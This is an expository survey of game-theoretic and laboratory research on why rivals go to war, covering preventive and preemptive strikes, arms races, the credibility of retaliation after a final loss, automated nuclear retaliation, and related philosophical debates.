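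Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war, including preventive war, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that confer power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build artificial superintelligence.

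The main rival explanation is that states fight because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve. Powell accepts that such mistakes matter but finds them a poor explanation for long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time both sides usually know a good deal about each other. McBride and Skaperdas make a similar point about the First World War, which continued after the trenches had brought stalemate. They suggest that the hope of lasting dominance may have kept it going. Axelrod took his examples of cooperation from the same trenches, but the soldiers he described could not win lasting dominance by defeating the unit opposite. These cases are consistent with the theory but do not test it, because nobody has measured how much the governments or rebels valued the future.

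### Testing the preventive-war argument

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested Fearon's model in the laboratory, where an experimenter can set the length of the future directly. Two sides divide a resource worth 1 in every round. The rising side makes an offer, and the declining side either accepts it or fights. A fight reduces each side's payoff by c and gives the winner the whole resource permanently. The rising side's chance of winning is p₁ in the first round and a higher p₂ in every round after that.

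The most that the rising side can give away in the first round is the whole resource. From the second round on, it will offer only just enough to prevent a fight at the new odds. Comparing this with an immediate fight, the declining side prefers to fight when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

As δ approaches 1, the right side approaches 0 and the left side approaches p₂ − p₁. In this model, even a small shift in power leads to war if the future is long enough, because the damage from one fight becomes negligible compared with a permanent loss of bargaining power.

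Tingley set p₁ at 0.3, p₂ at 0.7 and c at 0.2, so the critical δ is 1/2. When δ is 0.7, an immediate fight is worth about 2.13 to the declining side, while peace on even the most generous terms is worth only 1.56. When δ is 0.3, the fight is worth 0.8, and a first offer of 0.73 should be enough to prevent it.

Half of the 72 subjects played with a δ of 0.3 (a short future) and half with 0.7 (a long one). Once they had some experience, they rejected 51% of first offers with the short future and 63% with the long one. That difference could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The gap was much clearer among offers of 0.7 or more, where the rates were 35% and 61%. Among less experienced players, the overall rates were almost identical, at 55% and 54%.

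The direction of the effect supports the model, but the levels are far from its predictions of no war when the future is short and certain war when it is long. Low offers explain some of the fighting when the future was short. They still averaged only 0.63 in the second half of the experiment, while the model requires 0.73. Players in both groups also rejected almost every offer of less than half, which looks more like a demand for fairness than a calculation about later rounds.

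The two theories describe different obstacles to peace. In Fearon's model, war is wasteful and the rising side would pay to avoid it, but it cannot hand over enough in the first round. It might be able to buy peace if it could borrow against its future gains. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, no payment helps, because guarding the peace costs the two sides more than fighting. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war, in which deterring an enemy forever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat.

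In the experiment, everyone knew exactly when power would shift and by how much. Real governments have to guess, and one that guesses wrong may fight a war to stop something that would never have happened. Bismarck, who grew more cautious about preventive war over time, said that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death." The laboratory game also leaves out a possible remedy. Tingley cites a result by Chadefaux (2009) that the commitment problem can disappear if the parties can bargain over the distribution of power itself.

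### Promises, conversation and familiar opponents

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) kept the game at two stages and varied other conditions. In each stage, a rising player offers the declining player a share of 10 tokens. The declining player can accept, or fight for all 20 tokens at a cost of 5 to each side. Only the declining player can start a fight, so no one fights out of fear of being attacked.

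In the basic version, the declining player wins a first-stage fight 80% of the time and a second-stage fight only 30% of the time. Fighting in the first stage is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average, one more than the rising player can offer in that stage. Waiting is risky because a second-stage fight is worth just 1 token, so the rising player no longer has to offer much. A player who maximizes expected tokens should fight immediately. If the first-stage chance of winning is 70% instead, the fight is worth 9 tokens, and a good enough offer can prevent it.

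The table gives the results of seven versions, played by 470 students in Nanjing, China.

| Version of the game | Theoretical prediction | Declining players who fought at once |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | War | 56.6% |
| Initial chance of winning is 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player can make a binding promise about stage two | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players chat before each round | War | 28.9% |
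| The same pair plays all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 71.8% |

Binding promises reduced fighting only modestly, although they should have solved the problem completely. This was partly because rising players often promised too little. In 42% of cases, their two offers added up to less than the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from a fight. Declining players fought 59.8% of the time after these offers, compared with 31.8% when the total was 11 or more.

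Chatting had a larger effect, even though nothing the players said was binding. In every version the rising player also announced a plan for the second stage, but this made no measurable difference when the plan was not binding. Chatting seems to have helped players agree on a fair division. They often agreed that the declining player would get half of the total, either as 5 tokens in each stage or as 10 in the first and none in the second.

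Playing the same opponent throughout also reduced fighting. In that version, a player who lost a fight got a fresh supply of tokens and faced the same opponent in the next round. Because no defeat was final, players could build reputations and respond to earlier behavior, as in an ordinary repeated game. A player who lost a fight in the split-or-flip game could not. However, declining players were more likely to fight if they had fought the same opponent before.

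The cost of fighting made the most difference. When a fight cost 9 tokens, immediate fights had almost disappeared by the later rounds, and they were rare (7.8%) when the rising player offered everything in the first stage. Abbink and colleagues point out the awkward implication that the easiest way to make war more costly is for both sides to build more destructive weapons.

### When more arms mean more destruction

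The possibility that weapons make war too destructive to fight also underlies an objection to the split-or-flip model. *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith, Houser and colleagues, 2014) criticizes models in which a fight destroys the same amount however heavily the two sides are armed. If better-armed rivals do more damage, spending on arms makes peace more expensive but also makes war more destructive.

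Smith and colleagues also make the damage from a fight permanent, whereas McBride and Skaperdas let the whole prize return in the next round. Fighting then costs the rivals dY in every round, and it pays only when δ(e₁ + e₂) > dY. With a prize of 100, arms at 30 points each and destruction of 30, δ must exceed 1/2 for fighting to pay, compared with 1/3 when the prize returns. If a fight destroys at least as much per round as the rivals together spend on arms, it does not pay at any δ below 1.

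Smith and colleagues tested the argument with 108 students at George Mason University. Each player in a pair bought up to five units of arms at 10 points each, saw what the other had bought, and then chose cooperation or conflict. The prize was 100 points a round, and the chance of another round was always 3/4. Cooperating players shared the prize in proportion to their arms and had to keep paying for them. A fight eliminated the loser, and the winner no longer had to pay for arms.

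In one version, a fight destroyed 10 points a round for every unit of arms the two players had bought. A match lasted four rounds on average, so each unit would add 40 points of destruction, while keeping it for the three later rounds would cost only 30. Peace was therefore the better choice at any level of arms. In the other version, a fight destroyed 10 points a round regardless of arms, so fighting was the better choice once the players had two units between them. Players chose conflict 37.5% of the time in the first version and 72.4% in the second.

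When a unit of arms cost 30 points instead of 10, players bought fewer, but in the version where destruction grew with arms, they chose conflict more often, 55% of the time instead of 37.5%. The higher price made armed peace more expensive to maintain, and having fewer arms made a fight less destructive. The experimenters also rounded any losses in a match up to zero, which protected players whose gambles failed and may have added to this effect.

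The experiment is good evidence that people avoid more destructive fights, but weaker evidence that the link between arms and destruction is the reason. Players in the first version bought about three units of arms each, so a fight would have destroyed around 60 of the 100 points, six times as much as in the other version. A fixed loss of 60 points might have discouraged them just as well. The experiment also did not test whether a longer future leads to more conflict, because the chance of another round never changed. In the model of Smith and colleagues, a longer future still makes conflict more attractive, but the effect levels off. With arms at 10 points a unit and destruction that grows with them, peace remains the better choice however many rounds the players expect.

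## Why might two sides that both prefer peace strike first?

The rivals in the split-or-flip game fight because each can expect to earn more by fighting than by settling. Two sides can also fight when neither has anything to gain, if each thinks the other may be about to attack. Political scientists call an attack launched out of this fear preemptive, as distinct from the preventive wars that declining states start.

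The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could fall victim to this fear. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) illustrates the problem with a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think that the homeowner is about to shoot, or that the homeowner expects him to shoot, and so on. Each has a reason to shoot first in self-defense and knows that the other does too.

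A tit-for-tat player can cooperate first and see what the other side does, because a wrong guess loses only a few points. A homeowner who waits to learn a burglar's intentions may be killed before he can respond.

### How much risk makes waiting a mistake?

Suppose that two armed sides each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to wait or to strike. The payoffs to the side that chooses the row are invented:

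| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | −100 |
| Strike | 7 | −60 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. Striking a side that waits brings 3 points less, so neither side has a reason to attack a rival that is certain to wait. But if the rival attacks, striking is better than waiting because it limits the loss to 60 points. As in the stag hunt, both sides waiting and both sides striking are equilibria.

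The right choice depends on p, the probability that the other side strikes. Waiting is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p and striking is worth 7(1 − p) − 60p, so waiting is at least as good when

3(1 − p) ≥ 40p.

This means p must be no more than 3/43, or about 7%. A side that is 90% sure of the other's good intentions should therefore attack. Schelling's general rule is to wait as long as p/(1 − p) is smaller than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. Here those losses are 3 and 40. In Kehagias's duel, a player lost nothing by shooting, so any steady risk from the opponent made shooting the best reply.

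Now suppose that each side has a second-strike capability because it keeps some of its forces where an attacker cannot destroy them. This makes waiting much safer. A side that waits and is attacked loses 65 points instead of 100, so the extra loss from wrongly waiting falls from 40 points to 5, and the limit on p rises to 3/8, or 37.5%. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) credit missile submarines with providing this capability in the Cold War, because an attacker could not find and destroy them all.

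The calculation so far counts only retaliation's benefit to the victim, but retaliation also makes attacking less attractive. If it lowered the payoff for striking a waiting opponent from 7 to −50, each side would do better to wait even if the risk of the other striking were as high as about 92%.

Deterrence thus depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. As Schelling points out, this can reverse the usual advice on disarmament. Suppose a country needs 10 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, both sides have equal numbers, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one on the ground. If a treaty allowed 12 missiles a side, about 6 would survive an attack, too few to deter it. If the treaty allowed 40, about 20 would survive, which is enough to deter.

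A side can also make itself safer by giving up its ability to surprise the other. If the rival could always see an attack coming, striking would bring −60 whatever the rival did, and the side without surprise would do better to wait as long as the risk of the rival attacking was below about 64%. The rival would know this and have less to fear. Schelling suggests that a country might even pay to improve its enemy's alert system. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they cannot do business.

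### Do small fears grow into large ones?

Schelling tried to show that rational choice would make fears of this kind reinforce each other, with each side becoming more dangerous because it thinks the other is becoming more dangerous. At first, he found that this effect did not occur.

He gave each player a known probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident. With his payoffs, a player should wait as long as the other's probability is below 50%. Fear of the other's fear either adds nothing to the risk or makes war certain. If both probabilities are 20%, both players wait, and the risk from each stays at 20%. If one player's probability is 80%, the other attacks in self-defense, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too.

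Small risks accumulate over time and can push players over the limit. A 1% chance of an irrational attack at each turn adds up to about 10% over ten turns and 63% over a hundred. When Schelling had the players take turns, any player who expected the total risk to grow too large attacked at the first opportunity. A longer future can therefore also undermine this kind of peace.

The all-or-nothing result depends on each player knowing both probabilities. Abbink and colleagues describe a model by Baliga and Sjöström (2004) in which each side knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. If there is a small chance that the other side will arm regardless, a government that is nearly indifferent about arming does so as a precaution. A slightly more reluctant government must allow for that and arms too, and so on until both sides arm. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang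 and Padro i Miquel, 2008) finds that weapons deter attack when both sides have complete information, but can provoke preemptive attacks when each is unsure what the other will do.

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) separates three sources of such doubt, using Sparta and Athens as its example. Mistrust arises if Sparta is unsure what Athens wants or how strong its navy is. Misperception arises if Sparta mistakes a local commander's aggressive move for the policy of Athens' leaders. Misunderstanding arises if Athens builds up its navy to affirm the status quo and assumes Sparta knows this, but Sparta takes the buildup as a threat.

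Fears can also grow step by step if people react to danger instead of calculating. A frightened homeowner is more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar, who becomes more likely to shoot. Suppose each starts with a 1% chance of shooting and adds half the other's chance. Both chances settle at 2%. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 10%, which is above the 7% limit in the constructed example.

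Schelling described a rational version of this nervousness in military warning systems. An operator may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. With a given system, a government that demands less evidence before launching is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to start a war by mistake. The more it fears an attack, the more false alarms it will tend to accept, which gives its rival a reason to do the same.

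Both governments would be safer if they agreed to wait longer before launching. Schelling even finds that they would do best with no warning systems at all if peace is worth more than victory, the two are equally likely to attack deliberately, and their systems must be identical. An agreement to wait longer is hard to verify, though, because inspectors can examine a radar station but can't tell how long its commanders will wait to be sure an attack is real.

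### The preemptive strike game

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, tested whether people attack out of fear when they can gain nothing by attacking. Two strangers each received 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds during which either could press a button. If neither pressed it, both kept their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 yen and could no longer attack.

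About half of the players pressed the button. In another version, only one player in each pair could press it, so that player had nothing to fear, and just 1 of 26 did. The comparison is strong evidence that most attackers acted out of fear rather than a wish to hurt the other player.

The results suggest that players had reasonable grounds to expect an attack, although Simunovic maintains the opposite in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on these studies. If each player has an even chance of being faster when both press, pressing earns more on average whenever the chance that the other presses is above 18%. Half of the players pressed, so someone who pressed could expect 1,175 yen and someone who waited only 1,000. The fear was justified because so many others shared it, but everyone would have earned more if nobody had pressed.

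The 2017 article *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* reports a repeat of the experiment with 176 Japanese students and smaller losses. Each player started with 1,000 yen, and an attack cost the victim 500. By the same calculation, pressing pays only if the other player is more than 33% likely to press. This time 19% pressed, so waiting was the better choice on average.

The 34 students who pressed rated their worry that the other player would press first at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for those who waited. Only five said that a successful attack would satisfy them more than peace. The students answered after the game and may have wanted to justify themselves, but *Preemptive strikes*, a separate set of experiments, varied the risk of attack directly and found that a higher risk led to more strikes.

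In the Japanese studies, players attacked members of the other group about as often as members of their own. Both the study by Simunovic and colleagues and the later article grouped players by their taste in paintings, so the groups had no history of conflict. *War or peace?*, by Jing, Gries and colleagues, used the same game with American, Chinese and Japanese students and found more strikes where the students saw the rival country as a competitor.

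### The first-strike game and the arms race

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) studied the same fear in a longer relationship. Two players accumulate earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses all earnings so far, earns much less from then on, and can never deactivate the attacker. Deactivation brings the attacker no money.

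Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of this first-strike game to separate the effects of spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite, but players feared it so strongly that as many as 80% struck. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

Abbink, Dong and Huang added weapons to the game in their arms-race experiment, with 228 students at Monash University in Australia. Each pair played for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, both players earned money from a lottery and could spend one Australian dollar on a "rocket". For AU$1.50, a player could strike:

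- A player with more rockets deactivated the other.
- A player with fewer rockets deactivated only themselves.
- If the numbers were equal, a strike by either player deactivated both.

A deactivated player lost all earlier lottery earnings and received only 10% of later ones. If the players cared only about money, and each knew this about the other, nobody would buy a rocket or strike.

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets per player |
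|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Players cannot see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Half-rocket head start, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

When the players could see each other's rockets, 12 pairs stayed equal because both players bought a rocket in every round, and none of these pairs fought. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the lead appeared. Three players struck in the last round, when they had nothing left to protect, which looks more like spite than fear.

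Hiding the rockets prevented most strikes but saved no money. In 16 pairs, one player had more rockets at some point, and none of these pairs fought. A player who could not see the other's rockets risked self-destruction by attacking, so secrecy deterred attacks, as second-strike capability does. Players still bought rockets as insurance. Of the players who bought rockets in the first two versions, 82% gave security as their reason, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to deactivate the other player.

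One player started half a rocket ahead, so the two were never tied, but the weaker player could take the lead by buying a single rocket. Fifteen of the 21 strikes came when the gap was half a rocket. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A leader that far ahead is still ahead in the next round if the other player buys a rocket, so waiting is less dangerous. The players created these gaps themselves, so the pattern may partly reflect which players were more peaceful to begin with.

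Trade gave each player a reason to keep the other in the game. In the version with trade, the two players bargained over AU$7 in every round, and a strike by either ended this opportunity for both. Pairs that stayed at peace nearly always agreed on AU$3.50 each, compared with the AU$1.70 to AU$3.40 that a lottery paid. This modest gain cut the share of pairs with a strike from 70% to 27%. In the earlier model of elimination, too, cooperation was easier to sustain when the victor would be worse off without the partner.

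### Fear compared with greed

These games show that fear can start a fight, but they don't show how fear compares with the hope of gain. *A Study of the Triggers of Conflict and Emotional Reactions* (Caldara, McBride and colleagues, 2017) tested both motives at the University of California, Irvine. Each participant earned $10 by adding numbers. Some could then pay $1 to destroy up to $10 of another participant's money.

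When only one side could attack and gained nothing from it, 7% paid to destroy money. When both sides could attack, 18% did, though the difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.056). When the attacker could keep the money instead of destroying it, 72% attacked.

Greed was clearly the stronger motive here, but the design gave players little reason to attack out of fear. Both players decided at the same time, so destroying the other's money offered no protection. In the preemptive strike game, a successful attack did protect the attacker, and about half of the players attacked. Caldara and colleagues warn against comparing their versions too directly, because the results may depend on the amounts they chose.

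Disarming removes the other side's reason to fear an attack, but it offers no protection against someone who wants what the disarmed side has. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* suggests that a side might prevent attacks by disarming, since almost nobody in its game struck a player who could not strike back. It relates this to the debate over Article 9, the clause in Japan's constitution that renounces war. But an attack in that game brought no loot. In the experiment by Caldara and colleagues, 72% took money from victims who could not strike back.

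### Can small stakes stand in for annihilation?

Abbink, Dong and Huang acknowledge that students who lose their earnings in a laboratory can go home and recover. But larger stakes do not by themselves change Schelling's rule, which depends on the loss from wrongly attacking relative to the loss from wrongly waiting. Multiplying every payoff in the constructed example by a million leaves the limit at 7%, at least for a player who cares only about average payoffs.

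In the preemptive strike game, a mistaken attack cost the attacker only 100 of 1,500 yen. A mistaken nuclear attack could kill millions of people and ruin the attacker, so governments may be much less willing to strike than the players were. But a government that expects to lose everything if attacked may strike at a much lower risk of attack than a student who would lose 1,000 yen. The lower strike rate in the replication, where an attack took half of the victim's money instead of two-thirds, fits this idea. However, these were separate experiments, and in the replication 30% of men pressed the button compared with 5% of women, a difference that was not clear in the original.

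Almost everyone who pressed the button in the original game did so within the first second, whereas governments usually have more time and expert advice. Abbink, Dong and Huang think this might bring governments closer to the peaceful outcome that theory predicts. They add that rational players can still move away from that outcome if they have even a slight doubt that the other side is rational, or that it knows they are.

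## Is there any reason to retaliate once the loss is final?

A country that can still strike back after an attack has a strong deterrent, but only if the attacker expects it to do so. If the attack has already destroyed nearly everything the country wanted to protect, retaliation will not bring any of it back, and it may kill many people who had no part in the attack. Carrying out the threat at that point seems pointless, so a rational attacker may not believe it.

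### Why the threat fails in theory

In a simple version of the problem, an aggressor chooses whether to attack. An attack ruins the victim but leaves some of its missiles, and the surviving leaders then choose whether to fire them. The payoffs are invented:

| | Aggressor | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 10 |
| Attack without retaliation | 15 | −100 |
| Attack with retaliation | −100 | −105 |

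The 5 points the victim loses by retaliating represent whatever it still has to lose, such as survivors who would suffer from fallout or a further attack.

This game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the victim plans to retaliate and the aggressor holds back; in the other, the victim plans to do nothing and the aggressor attacks. The peaceful equilibrium exists only because the aggressor never tests the threat, so the victim loses nothing by planning to retaliate.

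Subgame perfection is a stricter standard that excludes such empty threats. A subgame is the rest of a game from any point at which the players know everything that has happened so far. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never expect to reach. We can find one by working backward from the last move. After an attack, the victim gets −100 by doing nothing and −105 by retaliating, so it does nothing. The aggressor foresees this and attacks, because attacking gets it 15 instead of 10.

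In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player using grim trigger, which answers a defection by defecting forever, still has reason to retaliate after being harmed, but a victim that has lost everything has no later rounds in which it could benefit from punishing.

The result is fragile, however. If the victim had nothing left to lose, it would get −100 whether or not it retaliated, and a plan to retaliate would be subgame perfect. A small doubt about the victim's rationality is also enough to deter the aggressor. If the aggressor puts the probability of retaliation at r, attacking is worth 15(1 − r) − 100r, which is less than the 10 points from peace when r is above 1/23, or about 4%.

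Zagare (2023) objects that classical deterrence theory requires the same players to be rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others. He quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect "us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us."

### Kavka's paradoxes

The philosopher Gregory Kavka asked whether a good person could make such a threat sincerely. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. He calls this a Special Deterrent Situation, which has four features:

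- Preventing a terrible and unjust attack probably requires a real intention to harm innocent people in return.
- That intention would very likely prevent the attack.
- Both the attack and the retaliation would do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the attack or less.
- If the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention even when carrying it out would be wrong. This contradicts the common view that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. He replies that most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the wrongful act never happens.

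A rational and morally good person, however, cannot form the intention to retaliate, because they know they would have conclusive reasons not to do it, and promising themselves to do it anyway does not remove those reasons. A vengeful person does not have this difficulty. Being good here prevents someone from forming an intention that it would be right to form.

This leads Kavka to conclude that a good person might have a duty to become worse, perhaps through a program of re-education that leaves them willing to retaliate. Someone who is already vengeful might have a duty not to reform.

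The argument relies on the premise that preventing a catastrophe can outweigh other moral considerations. People who think that only character and will matter morally can reject that premise. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, for example, condemned nuclear deterrence because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people. Kavka also expects few real cases to meet his definition, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working.

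### Gauthier's defense and retreat

In 1984 David Gauthier tried to resolve the conflict between intending to retaliate and doing it. He argued that if adopting a policy of retaliation is rational, so is carrying it out, even though retaliating would make no sense on its own.

Gauthier's reasoning is easiest to follow in Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Kavka thinks drinking would be irrational, since by then the money is already yours. But if you know this at midnight, you cannot sincerely intend to drink. Gauthier thinks drinking is rational, because people who reason that they should drink can form the intention and end up richer.

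*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) kept this answer for the toxin but withdrew Gauthier's earlier defense of deterrence. He now held that a commitment is worth honoring only if honoring it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking the toxin meets this condition because the drinker gets a million dollars for a day's illness. Retaliating in the constructed game does not, because a victim who carries out a failed threat ends up with −105, compared with −100 for making no threat.

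A general policy of making threats can still be rational on Gauthier's account. Suppose a firm gains 10 points a year for nine years because rivals fear its retaliation, then loses 30 points punishing a rival that cuts prices anyway. The firm is still 60 points ahead, so Gauthier would call the punishment rational. But he excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out. That disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained, so a rational person could not sincerely make such a threat.

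This exclusion is clearest when the retaliation itself causes the disaster. If the attack has already caused it, and retaliating adds only a little to the loss, the policy could pass Gauthier's test if it had given the country decades of peace that it would not otherwise have had.

Brams and Kilgour objected to Gauthier's original theory on different grounds. They thought it made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed retaliation. But with such a guarantee, the victim has no decision left to make after the attack, and so needs no argument that retaliating is rational.

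### Lewis's reply

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sided with Kavka. Gauthier had said that nobody can consistently accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. Lewis answered that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so it can be right to form the intention even if it is wrong to carry it out. But if deterrence fails, having formed the intention may lead to the wrongful retaliation.

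Lewis judged people in the same way. An officer who stands ready to retaliate may be protecting the country while being prepared to commit a massacre. Lewis saw no need to combine these facts into a single verdict on whether the officer is good or evil.

Separating the two judgments removes the contradiction but does not make the threat credible. An aggressor who expects the survivors to decide on the merits whether to retaliate will expect them to do nothing. The threat works only if the survivors would still act on their earlier intention after it had lost its purpose.

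Lewis had another argument that better supports the credibility of a threat to retaliate. He thought that real nuclear deterrence was not paradoxical, because no leader could know that vengeance was the only reason left to retaliate. After a large attack, a leader would not know how much of the country had survived or how many enemy weapons remained unfired. A counterattack might destroy some of those weapons or stop the war.

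Suppose that retaliating in the constructed game has some chance of saving something worth 50 points. If that chance is above 10%, retaliating is the better choice, because the expected gain exceeds the 5 points the victim loses by doing it. The aggressor then has reason to fear retaliation even from a victim that is rational and not vengeful. Lewis thought this was all the deterrence a country needed, since even a counterattack limited to military targets would be terrible for the other side.

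Kavka and Kenny objected that an all-out reply to an all-out attack would still be pure vengeance. Lewis agreed that such a reply would be wrong, but argued that leaders could not recognize an all-out attack while it was happening. Because his argument depends on their uncertainty, it does not apply when everyone can see that the loss is final, as when a court has already liquidated a bankrupt firm. Uncertainty can also be a reason not to retaliate, because a counterattack might provoke another attack.

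### Automatic retaliation

If the survivors might not retaliate, a government can take the decision away from them. Kavka mentions giving it to people known to be eager to punish, or to a machine. In the constructed game, if a machine always retaliates, the aggressor gets −100 for attacking and 10 for holding back. The threat is then credible, provided the aggressor knows about the machine before deciding.

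The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, called Dead Hand or Perimeter. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that, once activated, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. That official still had to decide whether to launch, but had orders and equipment for that single purpose.

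If retaliation is automated, nobody may be able to stop a mistaken launch. Suppose that a machine removes all risk of a deliberate attack, but that a mistaken launch would leave its owner with −105 points. Preventing an attack saves the owner 110 points and a mistaken launch loses 115, so the machine is worth having only if a mistake is at least slightly less likely than the attack it prevents. If the risk of attack is 1% a year and the risk of a mistaken launch is 2%, the machine makes its owner less safe. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn of hacking, and of operators who trust a computer too much to question it.

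To test whether automation makes a threat more believable, researchers asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO sent missiles or aircraft against its forces there. A randomly chosen group read that President Putin would make the final decision, and the rest read that a computer would launch automatically. Respondents rated the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the computer was in control, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% when Putin would decide.

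Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) reports similar results from over 1,000 other citizens, with a difference in credibility of more than 13 points. The 117 British members of Parliament who took part were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, but on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer.

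These results show that automation can make a threat somewhat more effective, but they do not directly test retaliation after a final loss, because Russia in the scenario was protecting a conquest, not avenging its own destruction. Respondents also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A real government would be reluctant to reveal the code that could prove its system existed, and might claim to have a system it had never built.

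Some governments have rejected full automation of nuclear decisions. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the US defense authorization act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a similar understanding in late 2024.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling proposed a less drastic solution, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still make one more likely, for example by putting its forces on high alert or giving local commanders the authority to launch. The other side then has to fear that events will get out of control, even if it is sure the government does not want a war.

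In the constructed game, this threat could be quite small, since a 1/23 chance of retaliation is enough to deter. It would be enough that one of several surviving commanders might retaliate out of rage or confusion, even if the victim's leaders were unwilling to.

A commander who might launch without orders after an attack might also do so during a false alarm, and a government cannot easily prevent this. If every crisis carried a 1 in 23 chance of war, ten crises would carry a chance of about 36%. Schwartz and Horowitz also point out that someone still has to choose to launch unless a machine does it. An opponent who is confident that every commander would refuse has little to fear.

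### Reputation and the desire for revenge

Retaliation can also be worthwhile because it deters later opponents. Suppose the victim could recover and face another aggressor with the same stakes. The victim loses 110 points in each attack, so giving up 5 points to retaliate would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of another attack by more than about 5 percentage points. After a final loss, the victim will face no later opponents, so it gains nothing from a reputation for retaliating, though others may learn from what happened.

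A reputation earned in smaller conflicts is not a full answer either. A government that always retaliated while it had a future may have done so only to protect that future, so its record does not show what it would do without one. The record would be convincing only if the government had punished others when it had nothing to gain.

Some people retaliate even when the loss is final. In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) assigned 742 American online workers to bargaining games in which two players had 60 seconds to agree on how to divide 100 tokens. If they failed, each received a fixed amount between 30 and 60 tokens. In two of the three versions, one player could then use a "nuclear option" that reduced the other's payoff to 0 and their own to 9.

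The players changed partners in each of the 11 rounds, and nobody learned until the end whether a partner had used the option against them. Using it therefore could not build a reputation or influence later offers. A player who cared only about money would never use it, and 85% of those who had it never did. Overall, players who had it used it after roughly one in ten failed negotiations, more often when they had little to lose and the other player had a lot. When asked why, 29% of those who used it named retaliation, 26% curiosity and 22% anger.

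In the constructed game, a one-in-ten chance of retaliation would be more than enough to deter an attack. The comparison is loose, because a failed negotiation is not an irreparable loss and the participants earned only about $7 on average. Heinicke and colleagues expect people to be less willing to use such an option when the consequences are larger. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an opponent cannot safely count on everyone to forgo a pointless punishment.

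The participants overestimated this danger. They predicted that players would use the option after about 17% of failed negotiations, or 24% in a version where players first had to activate it and could do so in view of the other player. Activating it worked to some extent, raising the other player's offers by about 8 tokens.

Even so, having the option did not significantly increase a player's earnings overall, while the other player lost about 2.5 tokens a round in the version where the option could not be activated as a threat. Fear led players to accept deals that earned the pair less in total than walking away would have. Such deals became 10 percentage points more common when the option was available and 24 points more common when a player could also activate it. On a scale where 0% is the worse joint result of agreeing or not agreeing and 100% is the better, joint earnings fell from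 84% without the option to 57% with it and 53% when it could also be activated.

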